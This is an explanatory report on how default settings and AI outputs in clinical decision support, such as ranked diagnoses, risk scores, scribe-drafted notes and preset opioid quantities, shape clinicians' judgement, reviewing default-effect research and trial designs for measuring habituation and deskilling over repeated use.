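# How defaults in clinical decision support change clinicians' judgement over repeated use

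## What decision support shows clinicians and what counts as a default

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or suggestions while they make decisions. Much of it is built into the electronic health record (EHR), where a hospital or practice keeps each patient's history, test results, prescriptions and notes. Older forms include drug-interaction warnings and ready-made sets of orders. Newer software proposes diagnoses, estimates what is likely to happen to the patient, and writes up the visit. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, says this shifts the clinician's job from making decisions to reviewing what an AI system has produced.

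A reviewer always has a starting point, and researchers have studied for years how much it influences a single decision. There is much less evidence on the separate question of whether using such starting points over a long period changes how a clinician judges.

### Ranked diagnoses, risk scores and prefilled notes

Ranked diagnoses are a list of possible diagnoses in order of likelihood or urgency. The two orders can differ a good deal, since an improbable but quickly fatal condition ranks low by likelihood and high by urgency. A risk score is a number or colour showing the estimated chance of an event, such as sepsis or a return to hospital, and it often comes with a threshold that triggers an alert. A prefilled note is text for the patient's record that software writes from a recording, earlier notes or a template, and that the clinician is meant to review and sign. The newest kind comes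 from an ambient scribe. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's roll-out, describes an ambient scribe as a tool that records the conversation, with consent, and uses a large language model to turn the recording into a formatted draft.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains which decision support the agency regulates as a medical device. The training provider CITI Program summarises the test as whether the software informs a clinician's judgement or replaces and directs it. Prioritised lists of diagnoses typically count as informing it. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA also wanted such software to offer more than one recommendation. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, reports that the new guidance drops this condition and does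 not strictly prohibit risk scores either. Software that offers only one recommendation may therefore now reach clinicians without review as a device.

### How widely clinicians use them

Measured adoption differs greatly depending on whether one counts hospitals or clinicians. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a survey of 2,203 hospitals that ran from April to October 2025. After weighting the responses to represent the country, they found that 73% of hospitals used AI to draft notes from recorded visits and 70% used it to predict risks for inpatients. The survey had no item for ranked diagnoses. The closest item was AI for clinical decision support of any kind, which 54% of hospitals used.

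A hospital counts as a user even if few of its staff use the tool. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) followed an academic health system that gave a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day in January 2025. By the end of March, 20.1% of visit notes involved it. Physicians' own reports are closer to that share than the hospital figures are. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February 2026, 28% of respondents used AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Scribe use was lower in Britain, where *Ambient AI in primary care* found that 14% of 1,003 general practitioners used one in August 2025.

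The diagnosis figure probably leaves out some informal use. OpenEvidence is a platform that answers clinicians' typed medical questions from the literature. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, its monthly users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 13.9% of their queries concerned diagnosis. These queries are at best a proxy, because a clinician who asks a question has already decided that it is open, whereas a ranked list can appear before the clinician has formed a question. The two kinds of tool are becoming more closely linked, though. In December 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reported that hospitals could now build the platform into their record systems at no charge.

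### Strict and wide defaults

Strictly, a default is what takes effect if nobody acts. Scott Halpern, Peter Ubel and David Asch argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007 that medicine should borrow defaults from marketing and use them for patients' benefit, and Penn Medicine's summary of their article gives much the same definition. The systematic review *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* describes a blood transfusion study in which researchers changed a default so that more patients would have a platelet count afterwards. Clinicians ordered the count for 7% of patients before the change and 59.4% after it. When the researchers reversed the setting to check that it was responsible, the figure fell to 7.5%.

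Ranked lists and risk scores rarely take effect by themselves, so the strict sense of "default" would exclude most modern decision support. The wide sense covers any starting point the software supplies that a clinician must act to change. Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues (2013) give an example in *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool*. They removed starch from the menu of fluids in the template that clinicians used for rapid intravenous infusions. Starch had not been preselected, and clinicians could still prescribe it elsewhere in the system. Mean starch use fell from 480 ml to 21 ml per patient. This before-and-after study had no control group, and opinion about starch may have shifted over its four years, so the menu change may not account for the whole drop.

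Findings about strict defaults do not carry over to ranked lists without separate evidence. In the platelet study, doing nothing was enough to produce the order, whereas a clinician who follows the top item on a list has to act, and may have good reasons for doing so. The wider sense of "default" also needs a limit, or it would include everything on the screen. It excludes observations such as a measured potassium level, which nobody expects the clinician to revise, and includes a proposed diagnosis, an estimate or a sentence of draft text, because each stands in for a judgement the clinician would otherwise have to make.

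### Five hard cases

A preselected dose takes effect when a clinician signs the order without changing it. No drug reaches the patient until someone signs, so the dose is a default within the act of signing rather than a strict default. Preselected amounts do affect prescribing, and they can also lead to errors. The review *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids* found eight articles on systems that filled in a default quantity, and six of them reported lower opioid doses. Hospital pharmacists and physicians in *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support* knew of prescribing errors in which a doctor had accepted an auto-filled order that was wrong for the patient.

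When a clinician must sign a draft note before it is filed, each sentence in the draft is a default, because signing files every sentence the clinician hasn't changed. The note as a whole is not a strict default, because no note is filed if the clinician does nothing. Omissions from the draft are also defaults. A symptom the software left out stays out unless the clinician remembers it and types it in, and an omission is harder to spot than a wrong word.

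The top item of a list has no effect if everyone ignores it, so it is a default only in the wide sense. Overriding it is mostly a mental act, such as reading down to the fourth item and giving that item weight. This is hard to study because it leaves little trace in the record. If the software also copies the top item into the diagnosis field of the draft note, the item becomes a strict default there.

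**A red score with no recommendation** is the most doubtful default of the five, because it proposes no action and the clinician usually cannot edit it. It still counts as one in the wide sense, because it gives an estimate of risk that a clinician who disagrees has to depart from. The threshold for red is itself a default in the strict sense, since every patient below it stays green until somebody changes the threshold.

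**A blank field** has no preset content. When the clinician has to fill it in, it is the opposite of a default, and *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* calls this arrangement active choice. In one trial in that review, primary care physicians received a list of patients eligible for a statin and had to choose whether to prescribe it, with neither answer preselected. If the field is optional and nobody fills it in, the record stays empty, and a later reader may take the blank for a "no".

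### Who sets the starting point

The company that sells the EHR chooses its initial settings, the hospital can change many of them, and the developer of a model determines how that model ranks, scores or summarises. These are often three different organisations. Among hospitals with predictive AI, Richwine and colleagues found that 74% had models from their EHR developer, 68% had models from third parties and 55% had built their own. For generative AI, which includes scribes, third parties were the most common source, at 85%, compared with 61% for EHR developers. Clinicians generally can't tell from the screen which organisation chose each part of it.

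Sometimes a default is chosen deliberately and clinicians are not told. *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems* describes a team that lowered the default number of doses after tonsillectomy, based on patients' reports of how much they had taken, and purposely did not announce the change. Compared with a control group, more prescriptions were then written for the new default number.

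Other defaults may not reflect a real choice. Stanford GSB's *The Power of Doing Nothing* reports experiments in which people, including medical students, decided which option to make the default for somebody else. They set the option they wanted the other person to choose as the default only about half the time, although 90.1% of the judgement researchers who answered a survey had expected them to use defaults to their advantage. A default is therefore weak evidence that anybody favoured that option.

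Whether a setting counts as a default depends on what happens when the clinician leaves it alone, not on why someone configured it that way. Clinicians may also read a default as a recommendation when nobody intended one. In *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, a resident took the preset quantity for the amount that should be given, and said of the market-leading electronic health record, "We're very hardwired to believe Epic."

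### Anchoring, automation bias and alert fatigue

Anchoring is staying too close to a starting value or first idea when later information should change the judgement. The anchor may be a number on a screen, a colleague's remark or the clinician's own first hunch.

Automation bias means following automated advice when one's own information or knowledge should have led to a different decision. AHRQ associates it particularly with time pressure and heavy workload.

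Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians respond less to alerts after seeing many of them, or many unhelpful ones. They react too little to the software, unlike in automation bias, where they react too much.

The differences are easier to see with an invented patient, who is 58, has been breathless for three weeks, and mentions once, in passing, some calf pain after a long flight. The software ranks heart failure first and pulmonary embolism fourth, shows a low risk score for embolism, and drafts a note that omits the calf pain. A pulmonary embolism is a clot lodged in the lungs, often after forming in a leg vein, and sitting still for hours makes such clots more likely. Heart failure may well be the right diagnosis, but the calf pain is a reason to check for an embolism.

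Anchoring occurs if the clinician reads the list, settles on heart failure, then recalls the calf pain and raises their estimate of the odds of a clot only a little when they should raise it a lot. Automation bias occurs if the clinician recognises the warning sign and would have ordered a test without the software, but drops the idea because the score is low. The two terms can describe the same mistake when the anchor comes from a machine. One way to separate them is to attribute the same ranking to a colleague. Anchoring should remain, while any extra influence that depends on the machine as the source should disappear. Alert fatigue does not apply in this case because a low score triggers no alert. It would apply if an embolism warning appeared and the clinician closed it unread because the last thirty had been false alarms.

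The three outputs also agree, which may make them more persuasive than they should be. If the ranking and the score both draw on a record that omits the calf pain, all three outputs reflect that one omission. They look to the clinician like three pieces of evidence against a clot but amount to at most one.

### Three separate questions

Researchers can test whether the output sways this decision by presenting the same patient to two groups of clinicians, only one of which sees the list, score and draft. They then compare how many clinicians in each group test for a clot.

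After two years with the software, a clinician may rely on it more than on the first day, or less, or may have learned when it tends to be wrong. A single comparison between having the tool and not having it cannot distinguish these possibilities. The review of EHR nudges found three studies of changed defaults with a year or more of data, all reporting that the effect persisted. These studies measured orders placed while the changed default was active, so they do not show whether the clinicians' own judgement had changed.

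Does the effect last without the software? For example, if the software is down and a similar patient comes in, does the clinician still ask about travel and sore calves? The platelet study is weak evidence against a lasting effect, since ordering returned to within half a percentage point of its old rate once the default was removed. But clinicians can order a routine blood test for months without thinking about it. The effect on what they notice in a patient's story could be quite different after software has picked out the important parts for them for years.

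## Why clinicians accept a preset option

The platelet default seems to have had little lasting effect after it was removed. Whether other defaults have lasting effects may depend on why clinicians accept them. A clinician who accepts a default to save a few clicks learns nothing about medicine from it, but one who takes it for expert advice may keep following it at a hospital with different software.

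Most of the research on this question comes from outside medicine. In the best-known case, organ donation, far more people count as consenting donors in countries that presume consent than in countries where donors have to sign up. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of defaults from many fields in *When and why defaults influence decisions*. In their summary for Behavioral Scientist, *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, they report an average effect of 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations across 58 studies with 73,675 participants. If half of people would choose an option unprompted, an effect of that size would raise the share to roughly three quarters when the option is the default. The effect varied a good deal between studies, probably in part because defaults work in more than one way.

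### Effort, advice and loss

The simplest explanation is that accepting a preset takes less effort than changing it. To change it, the clinician has to decide what to put instead, then click and type. In order entry, the clicking and typing take little effort, but the decision can take more, because there is often no obvious right number of tablets to prescribe for a strained back.

On the recommendation account, people read a preset as advice from whoever set it. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* summarises a 2006 finding by Craig McKenzie and colleagues that people perceive a default as an implicit endorsement by the policy makers behind it. The surgical resident who assumed a preset opioid quantity was the amount patients should get was reasoning this way. The Stanford experiments showed that this inference is unreliable. It also depends on trust.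 In *Systematic review of clinician-directed nudges in healthcare contexts*, Buttenheim and colleagues (2021) point to several defaults outside healthcare that backfired because consumers distrusted whoever had set them.

The reference-point account is based on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. People treat the default as something they already have and judge the alternatives by what they would give up. Prescribing 10 tablets therefore feels like withholding half when the preset is 20, but seems generous when the preset is 5.

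Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, tried to separate the three explanations. They asked members of an online panel to imagine that a contractor had fitted 18 light bulbs in their home, either cheap, inefficient incandescent bulbs or expensive, efficient fluorescent ones, and would swap them for the other kind without charging for labour. In the first experiment, with 190 people, 43.8% chose incandescent bulbs when those were already in place, compared with 20.2% when fluorescent bulbs were in place. People who said they had followed the contractor's apparent wishes, or had taken the easier option, were no more likely than others to keep the default. In a second experiment, people who decided quickly kept the default about as often as people who took their time.

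The reasons that came to mind predicted the choice. Participants listed their thoughts, and those favouring the default, the bulb already installed, tended to come earlier and in greater number. Dinner and colleagues explain this with query theory, which holds that people collect reasons for one option first and that this makes reasons for the other harder to recall. Their third experiment tested the idea by controlling the order of the reasons. The default moved choices by 39 percentage points when participants listed reasons for it first, and by a statistically insignificant 7 points when they listed reasons against it first.

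This is good evidence that a default can change which considerations a person thinks of, but much weaker evidence that effort and advice don't matter. The test of whether people treat a default as a recommendation relied on them knowing and admitting why they chose as they did. A contractor also has much less authority on light bulbs than a hospital has on drug doses. Dinner and colleagues expect all three causes to contribute, in proportions that depend on the situation.

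### The same default, hundreds of times

Each participant in those experiments chose once, but a hospital doctor may see the same preset every working day. The accounts lead to different predictions for that doctor, all extrapolated from single choices.

If clinicians accept a default to save clicks, acceptance should stay steady while the default is on and stop when it is removed, because a click takes about as much effort the five-hundredth time as the first. If they accept it to avoid thinking, the pattern is harder to predict. A clinician who once works out the right quantity for a common injury can reuse the answer, and should then drift away from a poor default. Another may accept the default hundreds of times without ever working out the quantity or forming a view. Until the default is removed, prescribing data would not distinguish that clinician from a colleague who agrees with it.

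If clinicians read the preset as advice, repetition adds little information, but their trust in the advice can change. *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults* (2024) explains repeated choices by assuming that people rely on small samples of their past experience. In the model, a person draws on five earlier rounds and picks whichever strategy did best in them. If a preset dose is wrong for one patient in twenty, five randomly recalled cases will include no failure about 77% of the time. The preset will therefore usually look flawless, and occasionally much worse than it is. Emergency doctors may get even less feedback than this, because they rarely learn how many tablets a patient left unused. Of the three accounts, the advice account most readily predicts a lasting change, because a clinician who has accepted the advice should keep prescribing similar amounts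 without the preset.

Under the reference-point account, a default's effect could either fade or persist with repeated use. Dinner and colleagues expect reference points to matter most when the options are relatively unknown, which suggests that the effect should fade as clinicians form firm preferences. But clinicians may come to see the preset quantity as the normal prescription. If a clinician thinks first of reasons for 20 tablets at every prescription, those are also the reasons the clinician practises most, and he or she may still start from 20 when the field is blank.

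### Defaults in order entry

Studies of real prescribing show that defaults influence clinicians, but few show why. Last and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of nudges aimed at clinicians. A nudge changes how options are presented without forbidding any of them or changing financial incentives. All six nudges that changed a default moved behaviour significantly in the intended direction, compared with none of the four that only gave clinicians information.

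The review based that contrast on counts of significant results, without pooling effect sizes, and only 33% of the studies had a low risk of bias on every criterion. One team in one health system produced 31% of the studies. The review also excluded follow-up papers on whether a nudge kept working in the same setting, and Last and colleagues note that little such work exists.

The review of EHR nudges also suggests that defaults do more than save effort. In its three longer studies of defaults, the effects persisted. According to EHRIntelligence's *Review Finds EHR Nudge Interventions Drive Care Quality Improvements*, every default change in the review improved care, compared with 79.2% of nudges overall. Nudges that changed only how much effort an option took had less consistent results, with the effect lasting in one study and returning to baseline in another. Two studies are very few,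 but if defaults worked only by changing effort, we would expect the effects of both kinds of nudge to last similarly.

*Effectiveness of clinician-directed default nudges* (2025), a stricter review, included only randomised trials aimed at reducing overuse, and found six. Reducing the default frequency of imaging during palliative radiotherapy probably cut unnecessary scans substantially. For opioids, three pooled trials of a 10-tablet default showed a 14.3-point fall in large prescriptions, but the confidence interval ranged from a 51.4-point fall to a 22.9-point rise. The unanimous successes in the older reviews therefore probably overstate how reliable defaults are.

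Some prescriptions match a new default because opioid prescribing was already falling. In *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) randomised 36 clinics and emergency departments in the Bronx either to a 10-tablet default or to their existing settings, typically 30 tablets or blank. At the sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose by 15.8 points, from 38.3% to 54.1%. The share also rose by 7.6 points at the control sites, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the default's effect. After adjustment, the default raised the share by 7.6 points and reduced the quantity by 2.1 tablets per prescription.

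The effect persisted. Relative to the control sites, the share of small prescriptions was a further 2 percentage points higher in months 6 to 18 than in the first six months. This counts against the idea that clinicians soon notice a default and return to their old habits. However, as in the longer studies of EHR nudges, the default stayed on throughout, so the study did not test clinicians' judgement without it.

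A default can work without clinicians noticing it. In *Implementing Electronic Health Record Default Settings to Reduce Opioid Overprescribing*, a pilot study of a 15-pill default, most prescribers were unaware of the change and said they based their decisions on the patient's characteristics. *Default pull* reports experiments in which a default shifted people's choices even when they did not choose it. If the same holds for clinicians, counting overrides will miss part of the default's influence, since a doctor who changes 20 tablets to 15 might have written 10 in an empty field.

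*Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities* reports on two emergency departments that introduced a 10-tablet default where clinicians had previously typed the number themselves. Prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3% of the total. Prescriptions for 11 to 19 tablets fell most, from 33.5% to 20.1%, while those for 20 fell only from 22.8% to 16.1%. The default therefore seems to have mostly changed prescriptions that were already close to 10 tablets, where clinicians have the least reason to object to it.

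### Whether prescribing followed each new default

Healio's *Default EMR settings improve opioid prescribing practices* (2020) describes an experiment in which Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues repeatedly changed the default number of opioid tablets at two urban emergency departments. The departments had preset quantities of 12 and 20 tablets for three common opioids. Over five four-week periods, the researchers randomly set each drug's default to 5, 10, 15 or blank, without telling the staff. They also collected prescriptions from the eight weeks before the experiment and the eight weeks after it, when the original settings were back. The data covered 4,320 prescriptions by 104 clinicians.

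Prescriptions only partly followed the defaults. Each extra tablet in the default was associated with 0.19 extra tablets in the prescription. Lowering the default by 15 tablets, from 20 to 5, would therefore remove about 3 tablets from the prescription, and a direct comparison of those two settings showed a difference of 2.9. Leaving the field blank led to 2 fewer tablets than a default of 20. HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020) reports that the average prescription before the experiment was 14.8 tablets, and that the effect fell to 0.08 tablets per extra default tablet in a model with several variables.

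Of the 15 possible pairs of the six default settings, the lower default went with fewer tablets in eight and made no difference in six. In the remaining pair, a default of 10 went with 1.4 more tablets than a default of 12. That result may have little to do with defaults. Only one hospital used 12 and only the other used 20, so any comparison involving either setting is partly a comparison of the two hospitals.

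Prescribing changed with the active default, so four weeks with one number evidently did not fix it in clinicians' minds firmly enough to cancel the effect of the next. This is modest evidence against a lasting effect. But the response was small, and clinicians may have been using their own judgement or carrying over a sense of the normal amount from years with a preset of 12 or 20. Comparing the eight weeks after the experiment with the eight weeks before would help, since the defaults were the same in both. The published comparisons merge these two periods because they group prescriptions by default setting.

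Clinicians also wrote only about 42 prescriptions each, on average, over the whole study, or roughly five for each four-week setting. An experiment with so few prescriptions per clinician can show that a new default takes hold quickly, but not what happens after hundreds of encounters.

*Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) compared prescribing in the four months before and after an emergency department removed a long-standing preset of 20 tablets for opioid prescriptions. Tablets per prescription fell by 15%, although some groups of clinicians may have kept to the old quantity. The study covered one site and had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the removal. But one would expect a partial fall if some prescribers had accepted the preset to save effort and others had come to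 think of 20 tablets as normal.

### Offering more than one alternative

If clinicians stay with an existing plan because leaving it is hard, adding alternatives might make them even less likely to leave it. Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir reported this effect in 1995. When physicians had one alternative to the current plan, 47% chose it, but when they had two, only 28% chose either. Designers of decision support concluded that they should offer few suggestions.

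Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, found the opposite, that physicians were more likely to change an existing plan when they saw several alternatives than when they saw one. The study gave 402 American physicians two written cases. In one, the existing plan was to refer a patient with hip arthritis to a surgeon. In the other, the physician had started to reorder an opioid for back pain when an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. Half the physicians saw one alternative per case and half saw at least two. Physicians chose an alternative in 62.1% of decisions when they had several and 44.0% when they had one. The gap was wider in the opioid case, where the figures were 56.4% and 30.5%.

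Random clicking would produce some of this pattern, because two of three options are alternatives where previously it was one of two. But random clicking would also predict a further rise with three and four alternatives, and the opioid case showed none: the shares were 55.2%, 58.8% and 55.2% for two, three and four. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians sorted the options into anti-inflammatories and everything else, and perhaps took the larger group as an implied recommendation. They cite an earlier experiment by David Tannenbaum and colleagues in which physicians chose aggressive treatments less often, by 11 percentage points, when the menu squeezed those treatments into one line and listed the preferred ones separately. (The order in which software lists diagnoses raises a related problem.)

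In the opioid case, the alert supplied the alternatives, so a physician who switched was still doing what the software suggested. The trial therefore does not show that more options make clinicians more independent of software. The second suggestion may have made the advice more persuasive. The cases were also artificial, with alternatives of similar risk and no patient waiting for an answer, so the size of the effect in a clinic is uncertain.

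### When acceptance is reasonable

The case for defaults is stronger than talk of bias suggests. Montoy told Healio that every electronic record in the country already has default settings for opioid prescriptions, so somebody has to decide what they are. Leaving a careless default in place is also a choice, and it affects every patient whose doctor is too busy to change it. A good default reaches a tired resident on a night shift as well as the specialist who wrote the guideline. It costs almost nothing to run, reduces differences in care that have no medical reason, and still lets the clinician choose another option. Judging by the evidence in Last and colleagues' review, information alone is much less effective.

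Accepting a default can be good judgement. If a team has studied how many tablets patients take after an operation, the default it sets is based on more evidence than one surgeon's memory. Clinicians also have limited attention, and reconsidering every routine setting leaves less of it for a patient's unusual symptom.

Whether a clinician should check a preset depends on how often it is wrong, how much harm a wrong one does, and how long checking takes. If a preset dose would harm one patient in 500 and looking up kidney function takes ten seconds, catching one harmful dose takes about 83 minutes of checking on average. That time is well spent if the harm is a serious bleed, but not if it is mild nausea. A clinician can therefore be right to accept some presets at a glance but not others.

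A default that suits most patients can still fail an identifiable group. Bachhuber and colleagues found no significant overall rise in visits or repeat prescriptions after the 10-tablet default. But for patients on the more tightly controlled opioids, the default raised repeat prescriptions by 4.8 percentage points and emergency visits by 1.7 points relative to its effect in patients on weaker ones. These results were exploratory, but they are consistent with some patients in severe pain going home with too few tablets. A clinician would use this default well by accepting 10 tablets for a minor sprain and changing the number for a fracture.

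Accepting a preset is therefore reasonable under two conditions. The clinician needs some reason to think that whoever chose the setting had patients like this one in mind, which was not true of the opioid prompt in the Practice Fusion record system. The clinician's acceptance must also depend on the patient, so that a relevant fact, such as failing kidneys, would have led to a different order. It is an error to accept the preset when such a fact is already on the screen or in the patient's story, or to skip an easy check that would have found it. Whether the patient comes to harm does not determine whether the clinician made an error, since an unread preset is often correct by luck.

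A clinician who keeps the preset for 95% of patients may be right every time if it suits 95% of them, so the acceptance rate alone cannot show whether the clinician is keeping it for the wrong patients. A better test compares how often the clinician keeps it for patients it suits and for patients it doesn't. Over years of use, those two rates could become equal because the clinician had stopped looking for exceptions, while the overall rate stayed at 95%.

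## How to define and measure change over repeated use

People who worry that decision support changes clinicians over the years rely on four premises. Each needs its own evidence, because a study can support one and leave the others open.

1. Clinicians follow the software's starting points more than they would choose them unaided. Besides comparing clinicians with and without the tool, researchers need a record of what it would have suggested to those who did not have it.
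2. This influence changes with repetition. Researchers have to compare long-term users with clinicians who are using the tool for the first time, on similar patients and in the same period.
3. Some of the change persists without the tool. Researchers have to take the tool away from long-term users and compare them with clinicians who never had it.
4. The change is not justified by what the tool has taught them. This needs a measure of whether decisions were right, since a clinician may have changed by learning something true.

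None of these premises guarantees the next. A tool could influence clinicians as strongly after ten years as on the first day, yet have no effect once it was switched off. That influence would matter a great deal to patients, but the clinicians' judgement would not have changed. The trials of opioid defaults provide evidence mainly about the first premise.

A change in judgement that persists without the tool can be an improvement. Suppose a doctor sees several hundred sepsis scores and notices that high scores in the first day after surgery are usually false alarms. The doctor starts to discount them and, even when the software is unavailable, is slower to suspect sepsis in a patient with a fast pulse after an operation. The software's influence has changed with repeated use, and part of that change persists without it. If the doctor is right about these patients, their judgement has improved.

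### Global, immediate, habituation and skilling effects

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that make most of this argument measurable. They consider clinicians who each make one decision at every time point in a series. In slightly simplified notation, Y(past, now) is the average outcome at one time point. "Past" is 1 if the clinicians had the tool for every earlier decision and 0 if they never had it, and "now" is 1 if they have it for the current decision and 0 if they don't.

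Suppose we measure the percentage of correct diagnoses two years after a hospital introduced a tool. Clinicians who never had it get 70% right, and first-time users get 80%. Long-term users get 76% right with the tool and 66% when the hospital takes it away.

| Effect | Comparison at the same time point | Formula | Example, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global (τ) | Long use of the tool against never having it | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | 76 − 70 = +6 |
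| Immediate (δ) | First use against never having it | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Habituation (Δ) | Long use against first use, both with the tool | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 76 − 80 = −4 |
| Skilling (λ) | Withdrawal after long use against never having it | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 66 − 70 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, here 10 − 4 = 6. The skilling effect is not part of that sum, and it equals the habituation effect here only by coincidence. If clinicians followed the tool too readily but still diagnosed as well as ever without it, habituation would be negative and skilling zero. Alternatively, they might lose some ability to work alone but do very well with an accurate tool.

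A hospital that measured only the global effect would find a gain of 6 points and correctly conclude that the tool was better than having no tool. It would miss that new users gain 10 points, and that its clinicians now do worse during a software failure than if they had never had the tool.

All four comparisons use the same time point because other things change over two years. Clinicians gain experience, the mix of patients shifts, and bed shortages can force different decisions. Wang and Baiocchi show that the change in the global effect since launch equals the change in the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. If the global effect has fallen from 12 points to 6, and the immediate effect on first-time users has fallen from 12 to 10, then repeated use accounts for 4 points of the 6-point drop. The other 2 might reflect unaided clinicians getting better at the task, which leaves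 less room for the tool to help.

If a tool does harm on first use but the habituation effect is positive, clinicians are learning to use it, and they could do so in training sessions before they use it with patients. If the benefit starts high and shrinks, as in the example, Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training, or offering advice only on the kinds of case where clinicians find it helpful.

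### Two ways to lose four points

A habituation effect of −4 has at least two possible causes. Clinicians may have begun to ignore good advice or to accept bad advice, and these problems call for opposite responses. To tell them apart, Wang and Baiocchi look at yielding, which occurs when a clinician follows a visible recommendation but would have gone against it if it had been hidden. If seeing a recommendation never makes a clinician go against it, the tool's effect on accuracy is the share of decisions in which clinicians yield, multiplied by the average gain in accuracy when they do.

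In the example, new users might yield in 20% of cases. If three quarters of those switches correct an error and a quarter introduce one, the average gain per switch is 50 points, and 20% of 50 gives the immediate effect of +10. For long-term users, an effect of +6 on accuracy could arise in two ways. They could yield in only 12% of cases with the same mix of good and bad switches, which looks like alert fatigue. Or they could yield in 30% of cases, with 60% of the switches correcting errors and 40% introducing them, which looks like automation bias.

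Researchers can estimate how often clinicians yield to a tool's recommendations by also running the tool silently for the group that cannot see them. They compare how often each group's decisions match the recommendations. The difference between the two rates is the estimated share of decisions in which clinicians yielded.

This is also the most direct way to test whether a change is justified. Clinicians who have learned when the tool goes wrong should gain more from each switch than at first. If they switch more often and gain less each time, they are relying on the tool too much.

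Accuracy can also stay the same while reliance changes. If long-term users accept more good advice and equally more bad advice, the habituation effect on accuracy is zero. Testing whether the tool's influence changes with repetition therefore requires the same four comparisons with clinicians' agreement with the tool as the outcome.

### A trial with staggered starts and stops

To estimate all four effects, researchers need four groups of clinicians at the same time: long-term users of the tool, those who have never used it, first-time users, and those who have just lost access to it. An ordinary trial gives half the clinicians the tool and the other half nothing, so after the first decision it includes only the first two groups.

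In *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation*, Basse, Ding and Toulis (2019) proposed staggering the starting dates for interventions such as promotional emails, which often have a large effect at first but little or no effect after people have received many. With staggered starts, each stage of the trial includes participants receiving the intervention for the first time. Wang and Baiocchi add staggered stops, and groups that have the tool throughout or not at all, and call the result a stepped double wedge design.

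With five time points there are ten schedules. One group of clinicians always has the tool, one never has it, four start using it at the second, third, fourth or fifth time point, and four have it from the beginning and lose it at one of those points. At the third time point, the clinicians who are just starting provide the first-use figure, and those who have just stopped provide the withdrawal figure. The never-users at that point include everyone due to start later, and the long-term users include everyone due to stop later, so most clinicians contribute to more than one comparison over the trial.

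The skilling estimate uses only the first decision after withdrawal. A fall in accuracy at that point could reflect a lasting loss of skill or a temporary difficulty working without a familiar screen. The clinicians who stopped early keep making unaided decisions until the trial ends, so researchers could check those later decisions to see whether accuracy recovers.

The staggered design needs many clinicians. Wang and Baiocchi compared it with a design that randomises each decision separately, using simulated trials in which clinicians became more likely to follow the tool with use. When long use raised the chance of following the tool by 20 percentage points, the staggered design estimated the average global effect more accurately than the other design once a trial had about 175 clinicians. When the increase was 5 points, it needed about 3,678. Most hospitals could not run a trial that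 large. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that two fixed groups work better for researchers who only want the global effect, but those researchers then learn nothing about the other three effects.

### Why randomising each decision can mislead

In many trials of decision support, clinicians see the tool for some patients but not for others, for example according to whether the patient's record number is odd or even. This design is easy to run, and each clinician serves as their own comparison. But the assisted decisions come from clinicians who have had the tool for only half of their patients, and the unassisted decisions come from those same clinicians rather than from people who have never used it.

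*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) gives an example with two judges who see risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. The same reasoning applies to two doctors. Suppose that following a tool in every case would raise the share of patients tested for a clot by 20 percentage points. When a doctor and the tool disagree, the doctor follows the tool 40% of the time at first. This rate rises linearly with the share of earlier patients for whom the doctor saw the tool's advice, reaching 80% when the doctor saw it for all of them. If each doctor has the tool for half their patients, both follow it 60% of the time and the measured effect is 12 points. If one doctor has it for every patient and the other for none, the measured effect is 16 points, which is the figure a hospital needs if it plans to use the tool for every patient.

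The error can also go the other way. Raji and Liu consider a judge who can act on only so many high-risk warnings and responds less to each one as they accumulate. If a trial shows the judge only half the warnings, the judge responds more to each one than they would if they saw them all, so the trial overstates the effect. Wang and Baiocchi found that, for tools that are right more often than not, randomising each decision understates the benefit if clinicians come to follow the tool more or learn to use it selectively, and overstates it if they tire of it. Researchers therefore can't correct the estimate without already knowing how repeated use changes behaviour.

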